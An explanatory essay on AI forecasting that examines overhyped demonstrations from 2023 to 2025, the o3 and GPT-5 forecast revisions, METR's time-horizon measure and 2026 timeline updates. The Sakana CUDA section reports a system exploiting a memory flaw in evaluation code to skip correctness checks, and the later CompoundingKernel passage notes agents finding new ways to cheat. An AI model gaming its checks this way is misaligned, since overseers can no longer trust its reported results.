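Another reply is that the rule assumes a reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs, which no human has done. ChatGPT led thousands of researchers to think seriously for the first time about where their field was going, and thinking can justifiably change a probability without new evidence. Carlsmith could accept this, since it places the mistake in the earlier, careless estimate. But it makes the 13-year change in the HLMI date harder to interpret. If many respondents in 2022 gave a year after a few seconds' thought, the change by 2023 partly reflects closer attention to the question.

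The same inequality also applies to sceptics. Critics who say that ChatGPT gave no reason to update because everybody expected it are claiming to have given it a high probability beforehand, but few of them had written one down.

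## Demonstrations of 2023 to 2025 that shrank when checked

Several of the AI results that impressed people after ChatGPT's release looked less impressive once outsiders checked them. One of the most quoted was GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 and put that at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

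### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

The exam's administrators do not publish percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4's reported percentile matched charts of scores from February sittings in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so scores are lower, with an Illinois median of about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez also worked out where GPT-4 would rank in other groups of test-takers.

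| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row of the table. When Martínez reran the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, versus 75.7% in the original test. He trusted the essay marks less because the graders were lawyers without bar examiners' training, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers whose marks were unknown.

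The bottom row is a harsh standard because it leaves out everyone who failed. It suits a comparison with practising lawyers, while the row above is fairer for a comparison with law graduates. The 90th percentile was far too high by either standard, and OpenAI has left it in its report. But GPT-4 did pass. States set the pass mark between 260 and 272, according to Fast Company Middle East. Among first-time takers, the corrected percentile rose from the 2nd for GPT-3.5 to the 62nd for GPT-4, which is still an enormous gain for one generation of models. The models of late 2026 are so much stronger than GPT-4 that a real top-10% score would not be surprising.

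### A perfect score on MIT's courses

In June 2023 fifteen researchers, several of them MIT professors, posted a paper that tested language models on MIT's courses in mathematics, computer science and electrical engineering. They wrote that GPT-4, with the right prompts, "achieves a perfect solve rate" on questions without images (quoted in Wccftech). Within days three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, responded with *What follows is a critical analysis*. They pointed out that some test questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so a legitimate score of 100% was impossible. The prompts included solved examples, some nearly identical to the question being tested. GPT-4 also graded its own answers against the official solutions, and the program tried another prompt whenever the grade was bad.

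Retrying with an answer key would raise anyone's score. A test-taker with an independent 60% chance of solving a question on each try would average 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%, if allowed four tries per question. When the three students reran part of the test without examples or retries, a little under 60% of the answers they had graded were clearly correct.

Three MIT professors who co-wrote the paper issued a public statement about it on 24 June, and the paper was soon withdrawn. AI systems later gained the ability it described. By 2026 they were solving open research problems, and undergraduate problem sets were no longer a useful test of the best systems.

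### The Gemini video

Google introduced Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, in December 2023 with a video in which a person draws, shuffles cups and makes hand gestures while a voice comments immediately, as if it were watching and talking live. Google made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", according to a spokesperson's statement quoted by Android Authority.

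In Google's hands-on video, Gemini appears to recognize a game of rock, paper, scissors from a few gestures. According to Google's developer blog, in the real test staff had given the model photographs of the hand positions and a hint that they showed a game. Google also admitted there that the cup trick sometimes fooled the model (Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* quotes the passage).

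Google did not concede a mistake. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini's development, replied that all the prompts and outputs were real and that Google had only shortened them. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, called the video "completely real" in an interview with Fortune (Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). The answers were real, but the editing removed the waiting, hints and failures that a viewer would need to see to judge whether the system worked live. Vinyals also posted a plainer demonstration, and The Decoder (2023) accepted that it showed the underlying abilities but noted that GPT-4 already had them. Within about eighteen months, OpenAI and Google were both offering the kind of product shown in the video, with spoken conversation about live video from a phone's camera.

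### Devin's freelance job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Its chief executive, Wu (2024), wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that the company had given Devin "real jobs on Upwork", a site for hiring freelancers, and that Devin could do them. A video showed one such job, which Cognition had picked.

Carl Brown, a software developer, checked the video against the original request. The customer had wanted instructions for running an existing computer vision model on a rented server. Devin wrote code instead, and some of the errors the video showed it fixing were in files it had created. According to ITPro, Brown did the job by hand in 36 minutes, while Devin worked for about six hours without doing what the customer asked.

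Most outsiders could not try Devin until December 2024. An engineer at Liquid AI then gave it ten tasks and reported one full success and one partial success in *Testing Devin* (2024). Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), at the research lab Answer.AI, counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 unclear results in 20 tasks in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. They could not predict which tasks would work. Devin once spent more than a day attempting a deployment that the hosting service did not support, inventing features of the service as it went.

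Together that is 4 full successes in 30 tasks, or 13%. Cognition's launch post had also reported that Devin fixed 13.86% of a benchmark sample of real software issues, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. The close match is partly luck, because there were so few tasks and the product had changed in the meantime. Still, anyone who relied on the benchmark instead of the video would have had about the right expectations.

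Cognition has since relied on its own usage data to make the case for Devin. In a performance review for 2025, it reported that the acceptance rate for Devin's proposed code changes had doubled. By May 2026 investors valued the company at $26 billion, and Wu was saying that it had never thought of Devin as replacing people (TechCrunch's *Cognition’s Scott Wu says AI coding agents shouldn’t replace humans* (2026)). The valuation is weak evidence of Devin's ability, but coding agents had by then become ordinary tools for programmers.

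### Sakana's CUDA engineer

A *kernel* is a program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, but few people can write good ones. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system in which language models wrote kernels, tested them and improved the best. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52×, but the publicity focused on gains of 10 to 100×.

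Sakana had published the kernels, and within days one user who ran them had measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a mistake in the code and said that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given wildly different results, which "should make them stop and think" (*Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*). Sakana admitted the problem the same week. Its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it skip the check for correct answers, according to the statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. Nobody had told the system to cheat, but it was searching for kernels that scored well, and those that avoided the work scored very well.

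The company then published a careful correction, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A revised system averaged a 3.13× speedup on 200 of the tasks, but 1.49× after the company removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. If it removed 40 tasks, for example, and these are simple averages, those 40 must have averaged nearly 10×. Some individual fake speedups reached 50 to 120×.

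Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted the bogus kernels in his newsletter Import AI (2025) that same week, but still expected an AI-optimized kernel to be in wide use by the end of the year. In May 2025, *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025), from Stanford, supported his optimism. It presented AI-written kernels that ran at 101% of PyTorch's speed on a large matrix multiplication and 484% on another common operation.

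Results from 2026 depend heavily on the set-up. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested seven leading models on the benchmark Sakana had used, with stricter checks and with PyTorch allowed to use a faster number format. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, and no model beat PyTorch on average. Systems that run long searches with many agents do much better. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), Qu, Wang and colleagues at Amazon ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once. By November their kernels were 4.40× as fast as an optimized PyTorch baseline across 209 problems, according to the benchmark site's timings. The agents found new ways to cheat, which the team caught with checks the agents did not control. The gain is large partly because the chips were new and the standard libraries did not yet fully exploit them. Language models can now do what Sakana said they could, but typical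 gains are far below 100×.

### Who gains

People who publish a demonstration usually benefit from it before anyone checks it. Cognition's launch post mentioned a $21 million investment and invited engineers to join a waiting list for a product that few of them could test. Google needed to show that it had caught up with OpenAI. Sakana had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors, including Nvidia. Staff at Casetext, which was selling a legal assistant built on GPT-4, helped produce the bar exam test. Academics also have reputations to make, and people shared the MIT paper more than 500 times in a day.

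Even honest teams can bias what the public sees by checking bad results harder than good ones. A team will look for a bug if its system does badly, but will be tempted to announce the result if it does astonishingly well. Critics have incentives too, since a debunking draws an audience and they can choose the least flattering comparison.

### Questions to ask of a demonstration

- Who chose the task? A task picked by the maker shows what the system can do on a good day. A fixed set of tasks chosen by someone else says more about a typical one.
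- How many attempts did the makers allow, and with how much help? Martínez found that GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly when simply asked, and 79.5% after seeing worked examples. Among first-time takers that is the difference between the 64th percentile and the 87th.
- Were the answers in the training data, or somewhere the system could look them up? OpenAI said that it had checked GPT-4's training data for exam questions, but outsiders can't verify this, as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out. In 2025 OpenAI staff credited a model with solving problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős when it had found existing solutions.
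- What was the baseline? The percentile depends on who else sat the exam, and a speedup depends on how slow the old code was.
- Could outsiders run it? They exposed Sakana's error within days because they had the kernels, while the journal article on the bar exam came out a year after the claim. OpenAI's first score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also came down when outsiders tested the version it released.

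### Right about the claim, wrong about the direction

Someone who learns that a demonstration was worthless should return to what they believed before it. The forecaster in the earlier worked example would go from 18% back to 10%. Dropping to 5% would mean treating a bad demonstration as evidence against the technology.

A small drop is sometimes justified. If Google could have filmed Gemini holding that conversation live, it probably would have, so the editing was evidence that it couldn't do so in December 2023, and much weaker evidence about whether it could in 2025.

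In all five cases, within about three years, later systems did most of what the makers had claimed. People who dismissed the claims as hype were right, but those who concluded that progress itself was hype were badly wrong. Five famous cases can't establish a rule, and companies tend to demonstrate things they are already close to building. Watson's failure in cancer clinics is a counterexample, since doubters were right about the product for as long as IBM sold it. Devin's doubters should have taken warning from the benchmark, where the best score had risen from 1.96% to 13.86%. Brown's criticism of the video did not address that result.

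## OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5: forecasts shorten, then lengthen

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. The public could not use o3 until April 2025, but OpenAI immediately published some of its scores, including about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems that mathematicians had written for the research group Epoch AI. The best earlier score was about 2%. Epoch AI had introduced the benchmark the month before, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought its hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least".

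The other striking result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 to test adaptation to new problems rather than stored knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

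The extra attempts were expensive. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reported on the day of the announcement that the cheaper setting had cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize later estimated that a private set of 100 puzzles cost $26 each at the cheaper setting and $4,560 each at the more expensive one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

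### First reactions

Many specialists were surprised. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called the FrontierMath result "far better than our team expected so soon after release". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told The Obsolete Newsletter that he had expected such a result to take more than a year. The newsletter's writer, a freelance journalist, had less reason to change his view. He had argued earlier that month that AI was still improving quickly at technical work, where most people couldn't see it, and he treated o3 as a continuation of that progress.

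Chollet had long doubted that larger language models would lead to AGI, but he called o3 "a genuine breakthrough". He thought it could now recombine knowledge when faced with a new problem. He also said it was not AGI, still failed some very easy puzzles, and might score under 30% on the next version of his test.

Opinion was divided on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers and forecasters often post. In the thread *o3*, one commenter asked why o3 was a bigger deal than "the last several times" a model had beaten hard benchmarks. He thought its high cost suggested brute force, which would work only on well-posed problems with easily checked answers. Another wrote that the possibility of dangerous AGI soon "can no longer be ignored". A more measured reply was that o3 had ruled out a small number of the points where progress might have stalled.

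### What outsiders found in April

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and both benchmark organizations tested it within days.

| Benchmark | o3 as announced, December 2024 | o3 as released, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | about 25% | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (new in 2025) | no full test | under 3% |

According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the public o3 tested in April was a different model from the December version, tuned for chat and using less computing power per question. The December version had trained on 75% of the benchmark's public practice puzzles. The April scores are for low and medium reasoning effort because at high effort o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score.

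Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, points out that both the model and the set of FrontierMath problems had changed since December. OpenAI had also commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see the solutions to all but a holdout set. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not made this clear enough. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that errors had affected 42% of the problems. Scores on the original set are therefore approximate, and some may have been too low, because a model loses marks for a right answer if the official one is wrong.

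### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate, because a model can't score more than 100% and nobody knows what 60% would mean for work outside the test. In March 2025 METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed a measure without a ceiling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI spends on it. METR calculates the trend in four steps.

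1. The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. One of the shortest, at three seconds, was to say which of four files was a shell script. One of the longest, at eight hours, was to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster on a graphics chip.
2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. The team took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks without timings.
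3. Each model attempted each task about eight times. The team then fitted a curve to its results:

   P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon.
4. The team plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

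GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and the doubling time at about seven months. A month of full-time work is 167 hours, or about 200 times 50 minutes, so reaching a one-month horizon would take between seven and eight more doublings. At seven months each, that would take about four and a half years, until mid-2029, which was also METR's central estimate. Growth had been faster since 2024, though, and if that trend continued, the date would be around 2027. The released o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, clearly above the long-run trend.

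### Objections to the measure

An AI with a two-hour horizon fails half of two-hour jobs, though people often assume it can be trusted with them. Horizons for 80% success are four to six times shorter. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), tasks that models can do half the time now should reach 80% success in about 14 months, or two doublings of the horizon. Some work needs 98% reliability or more, which METR's set of tasks is too small to measure.

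The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can mark them. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but were improving on them at a similar rate. Horizons also vary widely between fields. One of the method's designers, writing for METR (2026), reported that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

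In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question whether every doubling of a model's time horizon reflects the same improvement. They let a task's difficulty for AI rise with its length in any pattern, whereas METR had assumed a straight line. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the growth in horizon between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may overstate how much models improved. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

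Most of these objections concern the level of the horizon, but the forecast depends much more on the slope. If METR's horizons were all ten times too long, AI would need 3.3 more doublings to reach any given length, a delay of about two years. The slope also held up when METR repeated the work with more tasks, with a long-run doubling time of 196 days, the same as before (METR, 2026). It is more doubtful whether success on tidy tasks will carry over to ordinary jobs, and measuring the same tasks more precisely can't settle that.

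### What the AI 2027 team forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. In one of its two endings, the resulting systems wipe out humanity. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The scenario depends on a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do the programming of a company's best engineer about 30 times as fast. The team estimated when this coder would arrive in two ways, one of which was to extend METR's trend until the horizon was long enough.

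The title led many readers to think the team expected all this in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave a substantial chance of superhuman coders by the end of that year, but the forecasters' medians were later. According to Schwarz, whose company FutureSearch contributed to the forecast, the median was 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 for Eli Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. A year can be among the most likely and still come before the median, because the remaining probability is spread over decades of later dates. Kokotajlo had the shortest timeline and gave roughly even odds of AGI by the end of 2027 or soon after.

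The early dates relied on both METR's data and the team's view that doublings might get faster. The team reasoned that an AGI could in principle handle tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. The argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence on how quickly doublings would speed up. METR points out that in a later version of the team's model, changing this one assumption moves the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

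Lifland began to lengthen his forecast before GPT-5 came out. His median for AGI was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July. These changes came mainly from the forecasting models rather than from new demonstrations of AI capability. The first two dates reflected the models' early results, and the third followed corrections to them, some from an outside critic who had found mistakes.

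### GPT-5 and Greenblatt's revision

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, the best result at that point, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. People who had expected a leap were still disappointed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt explained why he now expected AGI later.

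Greenblatt had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible because companies were greatly expanding *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. This might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was almost two doublings short. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But the speed-up could have been a single jump with o3, followed by a return to the usual rate.

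He expected the time horizon to double every 170 days over the next two years. Going from 2 hours 17 minutes to two weeks (80 hours) takes about five doublings, so he expected a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. He gave only a 25% chance that AI would succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time by then, since this would require a doubling every 96 days. He thought it would probably take more than another year to automate research engineering, and perhaps 3 to 18 months more to automate the rest of AI research.

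Greenblatt's probability of full automation by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. The first change, from odds of 1:3 to 3:17, is a Bayes factor of about 0.53, and the second is about 0.82. He lost confidence mainly in the earliest dates. He also saw some support for short timelines, because a year of progress at or above the trend made it less likely that AI had peaked soon after GPT-4.

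Kokotajlo also moved his forecast, to around 2030. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End* (2026) quoted him as writing that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and described the team as backpedalling from a prediction that AI would probably be coding autonomously by 2027. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team complained of substantial errors in similar stories elsewhere. Measuring the change from 2027 exaggerates it, because Lifland's median for AGI had never been 2027 and had moved by two years between April and July.

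### Developers who felt faster

In July 2025 METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), an experiment on AI in everyday programming. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large, mature software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

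The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

This seems to conflict with METR's rising time horizons, but another METR finding partly reconciles them. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it, and AI performance matched what one would expect from the contractors' times. A task that takes a newcomer 50 minutes might therefore take the maintainer 3 to 10 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of such tasks, so an expert might easily spend more time instructing it and checking its work than it saved.

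The trial was small and covered only one kind of programmer and the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about how fast AI was improving. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that METR's follow-up in February 2026 hardly changed the estimate for the original group and found a much smaller effect among new recruits. METR called this "very weak evidence" because of problems with which developers and tasks ended up in the sample. The gap between the developers' impressions and the measured effect is the more useful result for judging forecasts. Some experts revise their timelines after trying a new model at work, and the developers in the trial misjudged even whether AI was helping them.

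### Was December 2024 an overreaction?

In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) wrote that o3's 25% score on FrontierMath had "really freaked [him] out". The next day Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, told him that he was also shocked and expected o3 to win an IMO gold medal easily. Early in 2025 the medallist tried o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI said had scored 32% on FrontierMath. As far as he knew, it couldn't solve a single recent IMO problem. He concluded that "we over-updated".

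He attributed this mainly to the form of the questions. FrontierMath requires an answer that a computer can check, such as a number, while the IMO requires proofs. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11%, a third of OpenAI's figure, and Glazer replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than the public could. The 25% was a selected result that OpenAI had obtained at great expense on a test it had paid for, and anyone who took it as a sign of broad mathematical talent had overreacted.

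The counterargument is that most of the surprise was still warranted after the re-tests. A rise from 2% to 10% on FrontierMath in a few months would still have been remarkable, as would a rise from 5% to 53% on ARC-AGI. The high December scores also showed that a model could give better answers by using more computing power, which gets cheaper over time. Glazer's guess was wrong about o3, but in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores at the IMO.

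So a moderate update was reasonable, particularly for anyone who had believed the reports in late 2024 that AI progress was stalling, but o3 alone was not a good reason to expect AGI within two or three years. Chollet's reaction has held up best. He called the advance real and doubted that it would carry over to his next test, though even he overestimated the score.

### Did forecasters misread August 2025?

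Greenblatt's revision is easy to defend. He had thought very fast progress in 2025 was a real possibility, and when it did not happen, conservation of expected evidence required him to expect slower progress than before. People who began with different expectations should have revised their forecasts less, or in the opposite direction.

Suppose AI progress could be explosive, steady or stalling, with an 80%, 20% or zero chance of AGI by 2030 respectively. Suppose also that a year like 2025 is three times as likely under steady progress as under either of the others. An enthusiast who was evenly split between explosive and steady progress should lower their forecast of AGI by 2030 from 50% to 35%. A sceptic who gave 5% to explosive progress, 20% to steady progress and 75% to stalling should raise theirs from 8% to about 11%. On these assumptions, sceptics who treated GPT-5 as proof that AI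 had stalled were updating in the wrong direction.

The best argument that forecasters lengthened their timelines too much is that they gave a single product too much weight. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that OpenAI had built GPT-5 to be cheap to run, not to be as capable as possible. If so, its modest score is weak evidence of what the company could do, just as the expensive score in December was weak evidence of what it could sell. By Greenblatt's own figures, horizons had grown about 50% faster in 2025 than over the long run, which gave little reason to expect AGI later, except to people who had been strongly optimistic.

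Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, about double that of GPT-5, which had come out less than four months earlier. That doubling was much faster than the 170 days Greenblatt expected, but METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, which included GPT-5's result. Nobody could tell from that measurement alone whether progress had sped up again, though within months several of the same forecasters were shortening their timelines.

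## Coding agents in 2026: forecasts shorten again

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the 50% time horizon that the best AI model would reach on software tasks by December. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Growth might have sped up, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours and gave a 20% chance that the time horizon would exceed about 40 hours.

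In February Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, called her seven-week-old forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (5 March 2026). She guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Going from 12 to 100 hours in ten months would take about three doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

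Programmers mostly use such models as *coding agents*. The model writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, often for hours, without a person directing each step.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or one to two years of progress, depending on the assumed trend.

The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to make the model fail. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. It had 19 tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the result depended on a handful of tasks. For many of the longest tasks, METR had only an estimate of how long people would take.

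In January METR had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, but adding much longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Having three people attempt a single 80-hour task would take 240 hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that policymakers should watch the slope of the trend, since it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. That is reasonable advice about the long-run trend, but it helps less with the question that divided forecasters in 2026, whether growth had recently sped up, because the answer depends most on the newest and least certain points.

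Cotra also doubted that very long tasks differ in kind from shorter ones. One person has to hold a whole eight-hour programming job in mind, but a team can split a month-long project into pieces. If most year-long projects are collections of jobs lasting a few weeks, an AI that can do 80-hour jobs might make steady progress on a project of any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra expected this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take someone two months.

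The Opus 4.6 measurement alone didn't justify moving from 24 hours to more than 100, but Cotra had other evidence, including agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Her estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 changed much less. She put it at 10% in January, wondered whether that was too high after other forecasters said it was, and in March again thought it was about right. By late summer, after a run of results in mathematics, she was rescoring her other predictions for the year in *hurtling through 2026*, five months early.

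### Tasks that are easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt, who had lengthened his timelines after GPT-5, shortened them again in the spring. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), he put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 26%, up from 15%. He gave a 30% chance to a slightly weaker milestone, where a company would be better off firing all its human AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020.

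Greenblatt had expected some good models, but Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both beat his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did too. He had also tested agents on software projects that would take people years. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. The projects suited the agents because the results were easy to check. An agent can write a set of tests and keep improving its program until it passes, so a bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project. On such tasks, when they needed no new ideas, he thought the 50% horizon was already somewhere between a month and several years. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now looked more like 20 times.

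In most AI research, checking an idea may require an expensive experiment, and someone has to judge which ideas deserve one. When Greenblatt gave the agents a hard problem in AI research, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. He thought this judgment was improving much more slowly than their other abilities. His case for shorter timelines therefore depends on how far very fast engineering can make up for mediocre judgment, which his tests could not settle. He warned that his estimates were unstable and had moved towards later dates in the week before he published.

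### The April update

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an AI company will reach a milestone called *Automated Coder*, the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. On 2 April the project moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast earlier by about a year and a half, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount.

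| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Brendan Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August, 10% to 90% range | January 2027 to April 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The team had added Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to its data and switched to METR's revised test. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now said 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

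Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. The change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, and somewhat less if doublings speed up as his model assumes. Opus 4.6 therefore shortened his forecast both as a point on the trend line and as a reason to lower the requirement. This was not necessarily double counting, because how far AI has come and how far it has to go are separate questions, but any error in his impression of Opus 4.6 would have had a large effect on the forecast.

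Evidence from outside the benchmarks also suggested rapid progress. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models such as o3.

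It was much less clear whether AI was now speeding up its own development, and Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* judged it too early to say. The most striking recent model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but withheld from general release. It was a single data point, and its capabilities could have come from an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic might not be able to repeat.

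### From time horizon to coding uplift

By August the forecasters had lost some faith in the measure behind their April forecasts. Nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would do, and people disagreed strongly about how much doublings would speed up, which could lead to very different dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight instead to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The simplest version needs three numbers, here with Kokotajlo's estimates:

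- uplift today: 2×, an excess of 1
- time for the excess to double: 5 months
- uplift at which a company has an Automated Coder: 20×, an excess of 19

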